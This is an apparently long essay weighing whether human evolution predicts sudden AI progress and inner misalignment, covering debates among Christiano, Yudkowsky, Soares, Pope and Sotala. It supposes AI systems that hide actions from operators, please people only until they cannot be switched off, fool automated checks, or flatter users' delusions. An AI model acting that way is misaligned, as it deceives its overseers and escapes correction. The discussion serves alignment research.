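Simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues show a sharp threshold in copying accuracy. If the population begins with widespread social learning, large brains and social learning evolve under many conditions once accuracy exceeds 85%. If it begins with individuals who learn mostly alone, which the researchers consider more plausible, accuracy must be close to 100%, because the population has to cross a fitness valley in which a little social learning is worse than none. They warn that they may have exaggerated this effect by deliberately making conditions hard for social learning.

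Simple forms of culture may be easier to reach. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that homing pigeons improve their routes over successive generations, and that researchers often count this as simple cumulative culture. In the paper's simulation, artificial navigators did the same without sophisticated communication or thought. The human threshold may therefore lie between simple and complex culture, with more gradual progress below it.

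### The target or the optimiser's skill?

In asking about AI, Ngo treats the lack of culture in animals as an oversight that developers could repeat. Rohin, a commenter on Ngo's post, objected that evolution was selecting for reproductive success, which a little culture may not have improved, so the lack of culture was not an oversight. Rohin would expect smooth progress even from developers as clumsy as evolution, provided they always judged AI systems by their usefulness.

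Rohin compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because they already know so much mathematics from physics. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else. Ngo replied that since culture eventually helps fitness so much, one can say either that evolution was not optimizing for culture or that it was optimizing poorly for fitness.

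Ngo used a thought experiment to separate the two views, in which breeders always choose the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Rohin expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than humans did, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence. Ngo leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Rohin also doubted that a monkey with slightly more culture than its companions would have more offspring.

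That last doubt is about a selection gradient, which biologists could in principle measure, though no experiment has come close in apes. In the breeding experiments, guppies and fruit flies became better learners within about 15 generations, which would take chimpanzees a few centuries. So an ability that had not been strongly selected for can sometimes improve quickly, which supports Christiano's argument. But those animals became better at a kind of learning they already had, and language may require more than improving an existing ability.

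*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that what a process optimizes for matters less than Rohin thinks. If small genetic changes produced a rapid rise in ability, there must be places where a small change in design has a large effect. Developers looking for the fastest improvement would be more likely to find such places than a process optimizing for something else. The post also questions whether developers pursue intelligence itself, since they mostly use narrow substitutes, such as skill at a particular game.

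A reader replied that Christiano's account does not require sudden jumps in ability. Evolution did not favour general intelligence for most of its history, and once it began to, progress could have been fast but continuous. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know how intelligence rose after selection began to favour it, and the fossil record is too sparse to show that in detail.

### From handaxes to nuclear power plants

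Yudkowsky answered Christiano in a live commentary, the first part of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. The same brains can build a nuclear power plant, which takes metallurgy, chemistry and other subjects our distant ancestors never faced. Selection cannot have prepared us for each of these separately, so some more general ability must cover them all.

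Evolution found that ability by changing relatively few genes in an ape. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes in design bring very broad abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. In his words, you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability". A change in what evolution selected for might explain when it found such a design, but the design would be possible either way, and AI developers could find one too.

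Yudkowsky also denies that a system with most of the ingredients for an effect must produce most of that effect. One of his examples is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but less than 10% of our impact on the world. Another is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of 0.999 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds, but if the average is 1.001, they multiply to about 22 billion.

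The chain reaction illustrates well how a tiny change can eventually make an enormous difference. It illustrates a jump less well, because just above the threshold the number of neutrons takes almost 700 rounds to double. Whether that looks sudden depends on how long a round takes. When Yudkowsky and Christiano were writing, nobody knew how long a round of self-improvement would take for AI systems.

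Yudkowsky concedes that generality will probably grow somewhat differently when developers aim for it, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to have general abilities. He also grants that it may well appear first in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he does not think this means AI will transform the economy gradually. Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption could prevent the four-year doubling, even if AI itself were improving quickly.

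In the discussion that followed, Christiano said the crucial question is whether people build the first version of a technology before or after the technology would matter a great deal. He gave the example of AI coding assistants, which were almost useless at first and which he expected developers to improve step by step. Heavy investment should make gradual improvement more likely, because sudden advances are easier in neglected fields.

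Yudkowsky's main point is sound, since humans show that a brain much like an ape's can support science. But getting from handaxes to nuclear power took more than a million years, and as Yudkowsky says, the later progress came from new ways of thinking, not new brains. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore reflects accumulated knowledge as well as a change in design.

### Culture as the cause

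In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that accumulated knowledge explains the whole jump. In other species, most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Human culture preserves some of what people learn.

Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is arbitrary. But if the estimate were 1,000 times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast as genes.

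Pope argues that AI development has no similar reserve of wasted learning. Developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and discarding what they learned. Each new model starts from scratch but uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would add little.

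Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they collect new training data for themselves. He expects these processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that they closely resemble it, because people also worked out how to teach one another and produced material to learn from, and Pope holds that this is what made humans so powerful. The objection is a good one, because Pope gives reasons to think that AI will not repeat the gain humans made when knowledge stopped dying with its owner, but these reasons do not rule out a new kind of feedback.

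*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes another way to keep part of the comparison. Steven Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. The comparison would then apply best to AI systems that keep learning for a long time without supervision.

Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's biology. Animals have many ways besides genes to pass on what they have acquired, including teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same, which suggests a considerable capacity for imitation. If passing on more knowledge would have been so valuable, it is strange that apes with this capacity did not do so. Kulveit suspects that something else changed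 first and made passing on more knowledge worthwhile. A reader replied that these other channels carry much less information than speech. That is true, but it does not explain why speech appeared in only one line of apes.

Kulveit also warns against inferring causes from the traits humans have today. Human children are very good at absorbing knowledge, but their ancestors lived with culture for thousands of generations, and selection may have produced this talent in response. Similarly, nobody would explain the origin of chihuahuas by saying that their wild ancestors were unusually loyal and harmless. In support of Kulveit's warning, *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports the argument that selection favours more accurate transmission because people have to keep up with a growing body of knowledge.

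Kulveit imagines a world in which an ape that repeats a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. Apes might have been able to learn the string for millions of years before one came across it. Their progress would then be abrupt for a reason unrelated to how much they can pass on. Since nobody knows whether human culture began in anything like this way, Kulveit concludes that Pope cannot rule out a similar discovery in AI.

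### Did the target really switch to intelligence?

Christiano's argument holds only if selection for technology and culture was weak in apes and became much stronger in the human line. Comparisons between species do not support Martin's stronger claim that intelligence had previously risen only through social competition, but Christiano's argument does not depend on that claim.

Selection for these abilities in apes was probably not negligible, since large-brained primates tend to use tools and learn from one another. But selection for *accumulating* culture was plausibly weak, because most of the benefit goes to later generations.

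The evidence for a late switch is poor. Brain growth accelerated across several hominin species, which suggests that selection strengthened over a long period, and Grabowski's calculations suggest that it was already strong at the earliest stage he studied. These results concern brain size, not the ability to accumulate culture, so selection for that ability could have followed a different course. The energy model comes closest to a late switch, because extra skills become much more beneficial some time after *Homo erectus*, but González-Forero and Gardner chose that change to make the model fit human brains.

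A late change in what selection favours may also result from a threshold. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, the rules of selection never changed, but learning ability began to increase rapidly after a long delay because one trait had made another useful. This can correctly be described either as a change in what selection favoured or as a point where small changes in design had large effects, so Christiano and Yudkowsky may be describing different aspects of the same event.

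Much of the human advantage in power came too late for either direct selection for intelligence or social competition to explain it. Industry and modern science arose within the past 2,000 years. Genetic evidence from that period shows little sign of selection for intelligence and, in Iceland, shows recent selection against variants linked to schooling. Pope's argument is therefore well supported for this stage of history, whatever started human culture.

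### Is usefulness a steadier target than fitness?

Christiano's contrast between evolution and AI developers is less clear than it seems. Evolution always selected for fitness, but the traits that improved fitness changed. Similarly, developers can always select for usefulness while the skills they reward change. For example, a model's skill at designing AI systems might be worth almost nothing to a company until the model is good enough to help, and a great deal afterwards.

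Christiano could reply that AI's usefulness will still grow smoothly even if particular skills do not. That is a reasonable expectation, but human evolution cannot confirm it. Evolution's counterpart to usefulness is fitness, and average fitness hardly changes in a population of stable size, so it could look smooth through almost any large change in ability.

Even if usefulness grows smoothly, other measures could still jump, as Christiano's own principle implies. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that can hide its actions from its operators. A system that could hide only 95% of its actions would have good reason to behave, but one that could hide all of them might not. The operators could see the system's work improve steadily and get no gradual warning of the change in its behaviour.

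The defensive version of Christiano's argument survives these objections. He points out that the human case is limited evidence about intelligence if the events he describes were likely anyway. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the view that intelligence tends to arrive in jumps, and thinks that an abrupt rise in human power was certain if that view is correct. If a similar rise had a 50% chance of happening even if the view is wrong, the human case at most doubles the odds of the view, which raises its probability from 20% to 33%. If that chance was only 10%, the human case could raise the probability from 20% to 71%.

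The biological evidence makes it fairly unlikely that evolution suddenly switched to selecting for intelligence. A history in which selection for intelligence strengthened gradually and culture then accumulated is much better supported. The argument works equally well with either history, so the human case is weak evidence that AI progress will jump.

Nothing in human evolution implies the stronger version of the argument, that AI progress will be smooth because developers pursue usefulness. Whether progress will be smooth depends on how well developers measure usefulness, how long they overlook good ideas, and whether AI systems that do AI research create strong feedback. Yudkowsky's claim that modest changes to an ape's brain made science possible also holds up, but it does not show how large a step AI developers will take when they find a comparable change.

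## The argument from human goals to AI goals

Evolution also features in an argument about what AI systems will want. To train a system, developers choose a training objective, such as a score for helpful answers, and a program repeatedly adjusts the system to improve that score. The resulting system might still pursue other goals, a problem that AI researchers call inner misalignment. The argument presents humans as an example of it:

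1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. So a mind need not pursue the objective that some process optimised it for.
4. So if developers train an AI system to promote human welfare, it may pursue something else.

The words "need not" make the conclusion modest. In other versions, the conclusion is that the system *probably will not* pursue the objective, which is a strong claim to base on a single example.

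### How Yudkowsky and Soares make the case

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a passage from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) in which Yudkowsky stresses timing. Farming changed human life without separating people's behaviour from fitness. Contraception and much other technology then arrived in a very short time by evolution's standards, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness disappeared together. Yudkowsky concludes that even hard training on an exact, simple objective does not create a mind that represents the objective and keeps pursuing it in new conditions.

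Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) concerns what happens once a mind can understand the objective it was optimised for. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot reason about their genes. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar in AI, where a system's abilities will begin to work in many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", and Steven Byrnes reviews the resulting debate at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

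Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) returns to the comparison with evolution in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

Many people want children, which seems to count against the second premise. *A lot of people want kids*, a page that Yudkowsky and Soares published alongside *If Anyone Builds It*, answers that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. People compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Few tyrants used their power to father thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950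 to two or fewer in 2023.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to all illnesses and is otherwise unchanged. They expect most parents would be delighted, which suggests that parents want healthy children, not copies of their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI system that cared about friendliness only in the way people care about fitness would eventually invent some equivalent of birth control, which would satisfy the system but be worthless to humans.

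In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares used a harsher example, in which someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build whatever would spread your genes most effectively. A person who wanted only inclusive fitness would be thrilled, but Soares assumes that readers would not be.

*Deprecated*, a reply to Soares that its writer later withdrew, argued that some people do maximise fitness, because they choose partners, careers and homes with future children in mind. Commenters answered that a real maximiser would keep looking for new ways to have more descendants. Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm do not seem to have spent their savings on surrogate mothers. The writer also said that during a first pregnancy, the survival of the family line came to feel more important than personal survival. One commenter replied that anyone who cared about inclusive fitness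 would already have felt a weaker form of this concern for cousins. A feeling that begins with pregnancy looks more like an evolved attachment to one's own children than a concern for inclusive fitness.

The second premise is therefore right if "pursue" means having fitness as a goal. Most of the disagreement is about a separate question, which is whether people's actual goals still serve fitness.

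### Family size before modern contraception

Sotala thinks that the first premise is inaccurate and the second misleading. His objection to the first is that selection favours particular, changing traits and not fitness itself, as the moth example illustrates. On this view, we should expect evolved minds to have the particular desires that once helped their ancestors reproduce, not a desire for fitness. For the most part, people do have those desires. They protect their children, feel jealous of sexual rivals and enjoy being good at things.

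The competition for promotions that Yudkowsky and Soares mention fits this view rather well. If Martin is right that intelligence rose because it won social contests, selection probably also favoured a desire to win them. An ambitious lawyer with no children would then be pursuing one of the things selection favoured most consistently.

Sotala disputes the second premise, arguing that people limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, and quotes evidence from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Foragers prefer small families because they have to carry young children when they move and feed them well into their teens. Farmers, whose children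 start working early, have more children.

Sotala infers that selection gave people a flexible way of weighing children against other things, which produces small families in some conditions and large ones in others. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern people to the habits of foragers. If so, today's small families come from the same weighing that foragers used. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, only 22% had no children and wanted none.

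Readers of the essay criticized this argument. Gwern objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a dangerous pregnancy that took a lot of energy. Another reader thought the danger was exaggerated, and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. A third noted that forager societies had enough births to replace themselves, unlike many rich countries today. Sotala agreed that infanticide and contraception are not equivalent.

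A bigger problem is that small families may have *increased* fitness among foragers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother who has eight children can't carry and feed them all, so only two reach adulthood, while a mother who has four raises three to adulthood. Selection then favours the preference for a smaller family. In a modern city, nearly all the children would survive in either case, so a mother with the same preference would have half as many surviving children. Sotala may well be right that the preference has not changed, but its effect on fitness has, and the argument about AI requires that kind of change.

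### What a constant criterion might achieve

Sotala regards human evolution as weak evidence that AI systems will keep to what their developers trained them for, perhaps more reliably than people keep caring about their children. One reason is that selection can turn against a trait it once favoured, whereas developers who train a system to classify pictures do not reward accuracy one month and penalise it the next. Another is that selection gave people many competing desires, so a person who chooses art over children is still acting on evolved desires. A system trained only to care about human values would have no such competing desires.

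One commenter doubted that evolution and training differ so much. Each training step makes whatever adjustment reduces the error on the current batch of examples, so the target of training also changes from step to step. If that still counts as one objective, then "whatever spreads in the current environment" arguably should too.

Developers also rarely train a system for only one objective. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the 2025 book, gives the example of chatbots that agree with a distressed user's delusions. Developers wanted these systems to help people, but they also trained them to be enjoyable to talk to. These mixed objectives resemble the mixed desires that Sotala finds in people, so Sotala's hopeful case applies to training with less mixed objectives than developers usually use.

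### Old drives in new conditions

In the main reply to Sotala, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a reader agreed that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand and that people still have the drives that selection gave them. But the reader argued that the argument needs only drives that used to lead reliably to survival and reproduction and now lead to other outcomes because conditions have changed. It doesn't need a single fixed target or the sudden appearance of new drives.

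The reader applied this to an imaginary AI system that wants to make tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it pleases them, because it can't make squiggles when it is off. Once they can't switch it off, it stops pleasing them and makes squiggles, though its goal hasn't changed. The developers had mistaken pleasing people, which was only a means, for the system's goal, because both produced the same behaviour during training.

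Gwern's example was sperm donation. Some donors have hundreds of children, and only an unusual desire for offspring sets them apart. A man who would otherwise have two children could increase his fitness about a hundredfold by donating on that scale. Another commenter put the cost at about $1,250 per pregnancy, since sending sperm to a recipient costs about $125 and has a 10% chance of success. Most men who know the potential gain and the cost still don't donate.

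Sotala answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them, and that this is enough to explain why men don't. This is true, but it concedes a lot. If a mind's behaviour depends on which situations its ancestors faced or its training included, developers have reason to worry about every important situation that training leaves out.

The Alignment Forum reader then explained why behaviour can change so much. Some drives, like the one that makes us blink, amount to little more than the behaviour itself. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, do not specify any action, so people have to work out how to satisfy them. For almost all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then people learned what causes diseases, and soon they had eradicated smallpox. They had the same drives as before, but could now satisfy them through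 vaccination campaigns and international health organisations.

Sotala found this example reassuring. People in the distant past would have understood why someone might want to destroy a disease, and might have cheered. They sailed to unknown islands, so they would also have understood the wish to reach the Moon. A warrior from a violent tribe might despise office workers, but he would recognise their desire for respect, and might come to like modern life if he could earn respect in it. Sotala wrote that people would generally be happy with the result if an AI system's values carried over to new conditions in the same way.

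The comparison leaves out the developers. An ancient listener sympathises with the doctors because they share the same basic drives, but the question for AI is whether the system has the drives its developers meant to give it. A system with a drive to keep people healthy might do surprising things with new technology, and its developers might approve. The squiggle-maker keeps its original drive just as well, but its developers didn't intend that drive. Sotala's examples show that drives can last, which is reassuring only if training produced the right ones.

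### AlphaGo, and a weak and a strong version

The reader had compared evolution with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Sotala replied that every winning position in Go gives the winner more territory, so training always pushes the program towards the same kind of outcome. Evolution instead gave people various motives, some directly about offspring and others, like the wish to make great art, only distantly related to reproduction. The reader saw no difference, because successful reproduction always means having many descendants.

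The reader also doubted that AlphaGo has any general drive to win that it reasons about, and thought it more likely has many separate tendencies suited to different situations in a game. Sotala expected the same, but thought training would at least have shaped all these tendencies in one consistent direction.

This agreement weakens Sotala's hope more than Sotala allowed. Training on a constant criterion may produce only a collection of habits that together score well, rather than a goal that matches the criterion. The difference would never show in Go, because the rules stay the same after training. Outside board games, conditions change, and the habits may no longer score well. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments on trained models.

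Sotala eventually distinguished two versions of the standard argument. The weak version holds that a drive's original evolutionary purpose doesn't determine its later effects, so developers have no particular reason to expect an AI system to keep pursuing its training goal when conditions change enough. The strong version holds that human history gives a positive reason to expect the system's behaviour to depart from that goal beyond recognition. Sotala accepts the weak version but rejects the strong one, partly because it assumes that evolution consistently optimised for one thing. Without that assumption, people's mixed goals could simply reflect the several things evolution selected for, rather than a dramatic departure from a single target.

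The reader replied that the weak version was the only argument for inner misalignment, and a sufficient one. It is enough to show that the problem is possible and that good behaviour in training does not rule it out, but not how likely a disaster is. Estimating that requires knowing what drives training tends to produce and how differently those drives would act in a system with much more power, and the human case provides little evidence about either.

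### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion, that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. In the AI disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, people end up with nothing they value. The evolutionary equivalent would be a species that became too clever to bother reproducing and died out. If that were common, Cannell argues, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities, and we have found none. Many individual people don't reproduce, but selection always involves many variants, most of which are lost.

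A reader objected that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to others*, whatever happens to total numbers. A trait can spread while making everyone worse off, as in the competition model, and the reader added that it can spread even if the species then dies out. Cannell replied that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one.

The reader is right about selection, and Cannell is right that nothing resembling extinction has happened. But the missing ruins are weak evidence, because human-like intelligence may be so rare that no other species reached the point where it could fail in this way. Moreover, the human population grew because people who wanted food, health and living children became better at getting them. For a long time those desires also increased the number of their descendants, but they now do so much less. In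 the same discussion, a commenter defending humanity's success put the world's birth rate at 2.3 children per woman, only a little above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *If Anyone Builds It* that what people want has only recently diverged from reproduction and will probably diverge further. They argue that people have taken every technology that offered them more of what they like at the expense of their genes, and that a treatment that replaced DNA would be the next step. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that small mismatches between goals grow when someone pursues those goals to an extreme, because the best way to get one thing is seldom the best way to get another.

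Cannell considers this circular because it supports a prediction about AI with a prediction about humans. In the discussion of Sotala's essay, a commenter who took Cannell's side compared it to seeing the numbers 0, 1, 3, 7 and rejecting the obvious pattern, in which 15 comes next, because one expects 31. The complaint is fair when applied to treating human extinction, or a world without DNA, as historical evidence. It is less fair to the DNA example itself, which is about what parents want now. A parent who would happily accept the treatment does not value DNA for its own sake, even if nobody ever invents the treatment.

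Other commenters thought that selection would eventually correct low birth rates, because people who strongly want children will leave more descendants who want them too. That is plausible if conditions stay stable for many generations. But natural selection continues without anyone's involvement, while developers can retrain an AI system only if they notice the problem and still control the system.

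### Breeding dogs and training models

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares drew their analogy from the wrong part of biology. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI models, calculates whether a small increase in each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) would raise or lower the score, then adjusts them all accordingly. The post compares developers to breeders because developers choose the examples and the rewards.

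Dogs are its main example. After about 10,000 years with humans, they have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders never wanted dogs to maximise fitness in every possible environment, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure for not doing so.

The post admits that tame dogs do not prove safety at higher levels of ability. Superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who would play with them more. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and breeding does not rule it out, because breeders can select only for behaviour that the animals have a chance to show. The analogy is better evidence that training can produce good behaviour under familiar conditions, which Yudkowsky and Soares can accept.

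A stronger criticism in the post is that evolution could not have rewarded people for pursuing inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept until Hamilton. An AI model can explain inclusive fitness and describe what its developers want from it, so training may be able to attach the model's motives to a concept it already has. According to the post, understanding a value does not guarantee caring about it, but some models do recognise when a user holds an irrational belief out of distress and gently challenge the belief.

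This makes the human case less informative about AI. Soares stresses that people who learn about inclusive fitness do not adopt it as a goal. But they learn about it long after their desires have formed, whereas a model may learn what its developers want before or while training shapes its goals. One of Sotala's commenters also argued that a mutation making people care directly about their fitness, without harming their other abilities, would surely have spread but was almost impossible.

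Yudkowsky and Soares had already discussed some of these differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, and they find them worrying. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which hold roughly 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. Evolution had to build a whole brain from that, so it needed simple solutions. The genome could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, and making people actually care about honesty was a simple way to make them seem trustworthy. Gradient descent has far more room to work with. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, has 405 billion parameters, about 135 for every base in the genome. It can store enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound honest without acquiring any general concern for honesty.

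Similarly, a model can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a model's fluent talk about friendship is little evidence of friendliness. They also doubt that developers could make AI systems kind by training them in imitation hunter-gatherer tribes, partly because biologists do not know all the causes of human kindness, and partly because a different optimisation method would probably find different solutions.

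Both sides are describing the precision of gradient descent, which can adjust billions of parameters. This makes it precise enough to instil either a complicated human value or a convincing imitation of one. The result depends on whether the training examples distinguish the two, which we can't learn from evolution. The defender of the selective breeding analogy reaches much the same view, and recommends studying trained models directly instead of looking for a perfect analogy.

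People can also reject the comparison with evolution and still worry about misalignment. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI and considers the argument that good behaviour will carry over to new situations better than abilities do, but remains mostly pessimistic. Criticizing the analogy therefore removes one reason to expect misalignment but does not show that training is safe.

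### Which version needs a single target?

In the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, one commenter sorted claims about AI training by strength. The weakest is that a model trained on some reward will not necessarily want that reward. The commenter thought everyone accepts this and cited evolution as an example. The strongest is that such a model cannot want the reward, which the commenter considered false and thought almost nobody believes. Claims about how likely a model is to fail catastrophically if its developers take no special care fall in between. The commenter guessed about 50% for the kind of AI they expected, but did not base that number on evolution, which they thought was too different from AI training to yield an estimate.

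The weakest claim does not depend on evolution having had a single target. Suppose selection favoured a taste for sugar in one period, a desire for high rank in another, and affection for children throughout. Each desire would have arisen because it improved fitness at the time, and each could stop improving fitness when conditions changed. This would be true whether intelligence evolved for foraging or for outwitting rivals.

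The strong version of the argument does depend on it. In that version, evolution was a long and intense effort to instil one goal, and it failed completely, so developers who try to instil one goal will probably fail as well. But fitness was constant only as the measure of success. No human ancestor could have represented it as a goal, and the traits that improved it kept changing. It is therefore unsurprising that people don't want fitness, and this is weak evidence about a system that can understand its objective and receives feedback on it at every step.

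Sotala's optimistic conclusion has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a constant criterion will produce a mind that keeps to it. Fitness was as constant as any criterion could be, yet it did not produce such minds. Developers would also need their rewards to favour the intended goal over everything else that produces the same behaviour in training. If an AI system would please its users whether it cared about them or only wanted to avoid being switched off, even consistent rewards for pleasing them would not reveal its motive.

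## What machine learning shows about direct and indirect optimisation

Developers make a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in several stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then reward it for answers that people rate highly and for solutions that pass a computer's checks. Finally, they choose which of the resulting models to release and build on. Unlike biologists who study extinct apes, developers know the objective at each stage and can repeat the training with one thing changed.

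### From selection to training

In pretraining, the counterpart of fitness is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. The effect on the loss that gradient descent calculates for each parameter closely resembles a selection gradient. But parameters are more like genes than like traits. An ability such as arithmetic depends on a great many of them, so for small steps

change in ability ≈ sum over all parameters of (effect of the parameter on the ability × change in the parameter)

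Suppose a model has only two parameters, and a training step raises the first by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. If each unit of the first adds 1 to arithmetic ability and each unit of the second adds 2, arithmetic improves by 0.03 + 0.02, or 0.05. If each unit of the first adds 1 to rhyming ability and each unit of the second subtracts 3, rhyming changes by 0.03 − 0.03, or zero. We can't tell from the formula whether arithmetic improved because it helped the model predict text, which would be mediated selection, or because it depends on the same parameters as something else that did, which would be a correlated response. Telling them apart takes an experiment.

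However, gradient descent improves a single model, whereas natural selection needs a population in which some individuals leave more offspring than others.

Training favours whatever trait would lower the loss at that point, so the favoured trait changes even though the objective does not. An untrained language model gains most by learning which words are common. Once it knows that, more of its remaining errors come where good prediction takes knowledge or reasoning, such as in the answer to a sum.

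| Stage | Counterpart of fitness | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Accuracy of the predictions | Any knowledge or skill that improves them |
| Learning from human ratings | Score from a second model that imitates the raters | Being helpful, but also seeming helpful |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Whether the answer passes an automatic check | Accurate reasoning, but also tricks that fool the check |
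| Developers' choice between models | Test results, safety, running costs and sales | Whatever the company and its customers value |

The measure of success changes between training stages, which never happened in evolution. A model first learns to predict text. Later stages reward it for something else, and it keeps whatever behaviour they do not change.

### Does predicting text select for intelligence?

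Developers usually express the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average loss per word over a whole text, so lower is better.

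In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models on a sample of its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures are averages per token (a word or piece of a word), the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

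Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. In biological terms, this is a claim about mediated selection. Training rewards prediction, and intelligence improves prediction, so prediction has the same role here as rank had in the monkey troop.

But a model can be intelligent and still predict text badly. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* describes, in a footnote, a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. So although intelligence usually improves prediction, predictive performance is not a measure of intelligence itself.

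Real models also differ in ability when they predict equally well. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives figures from the AI company Anthropic, which scores models on an index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted better than o3, with a log-perplexity of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

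Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress happens without better prediction, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters released between January 2025 and July 2026. A regression on log-perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on a similar index from the research group Epoch AI. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models were improving. The estimate is rough because the margin of error on that share runs from 35% to 75%, and release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months.

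None of this refutes Pachocki. If GPT-4o and o1 predict equally well, prediction may still explain most of what they have in common, though not how they differ. Similarly, social contests that were equally intense in every primate species could not explain differences in brain size. The fairest reading is that text prediction selects for as much intelligence as it requires, and later training selects for particular uses of that intelligence.

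### What happened when the target changed

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was AI's closest parallel to the late switch Martin and Christiano described in human evolution. Developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever led to reward.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

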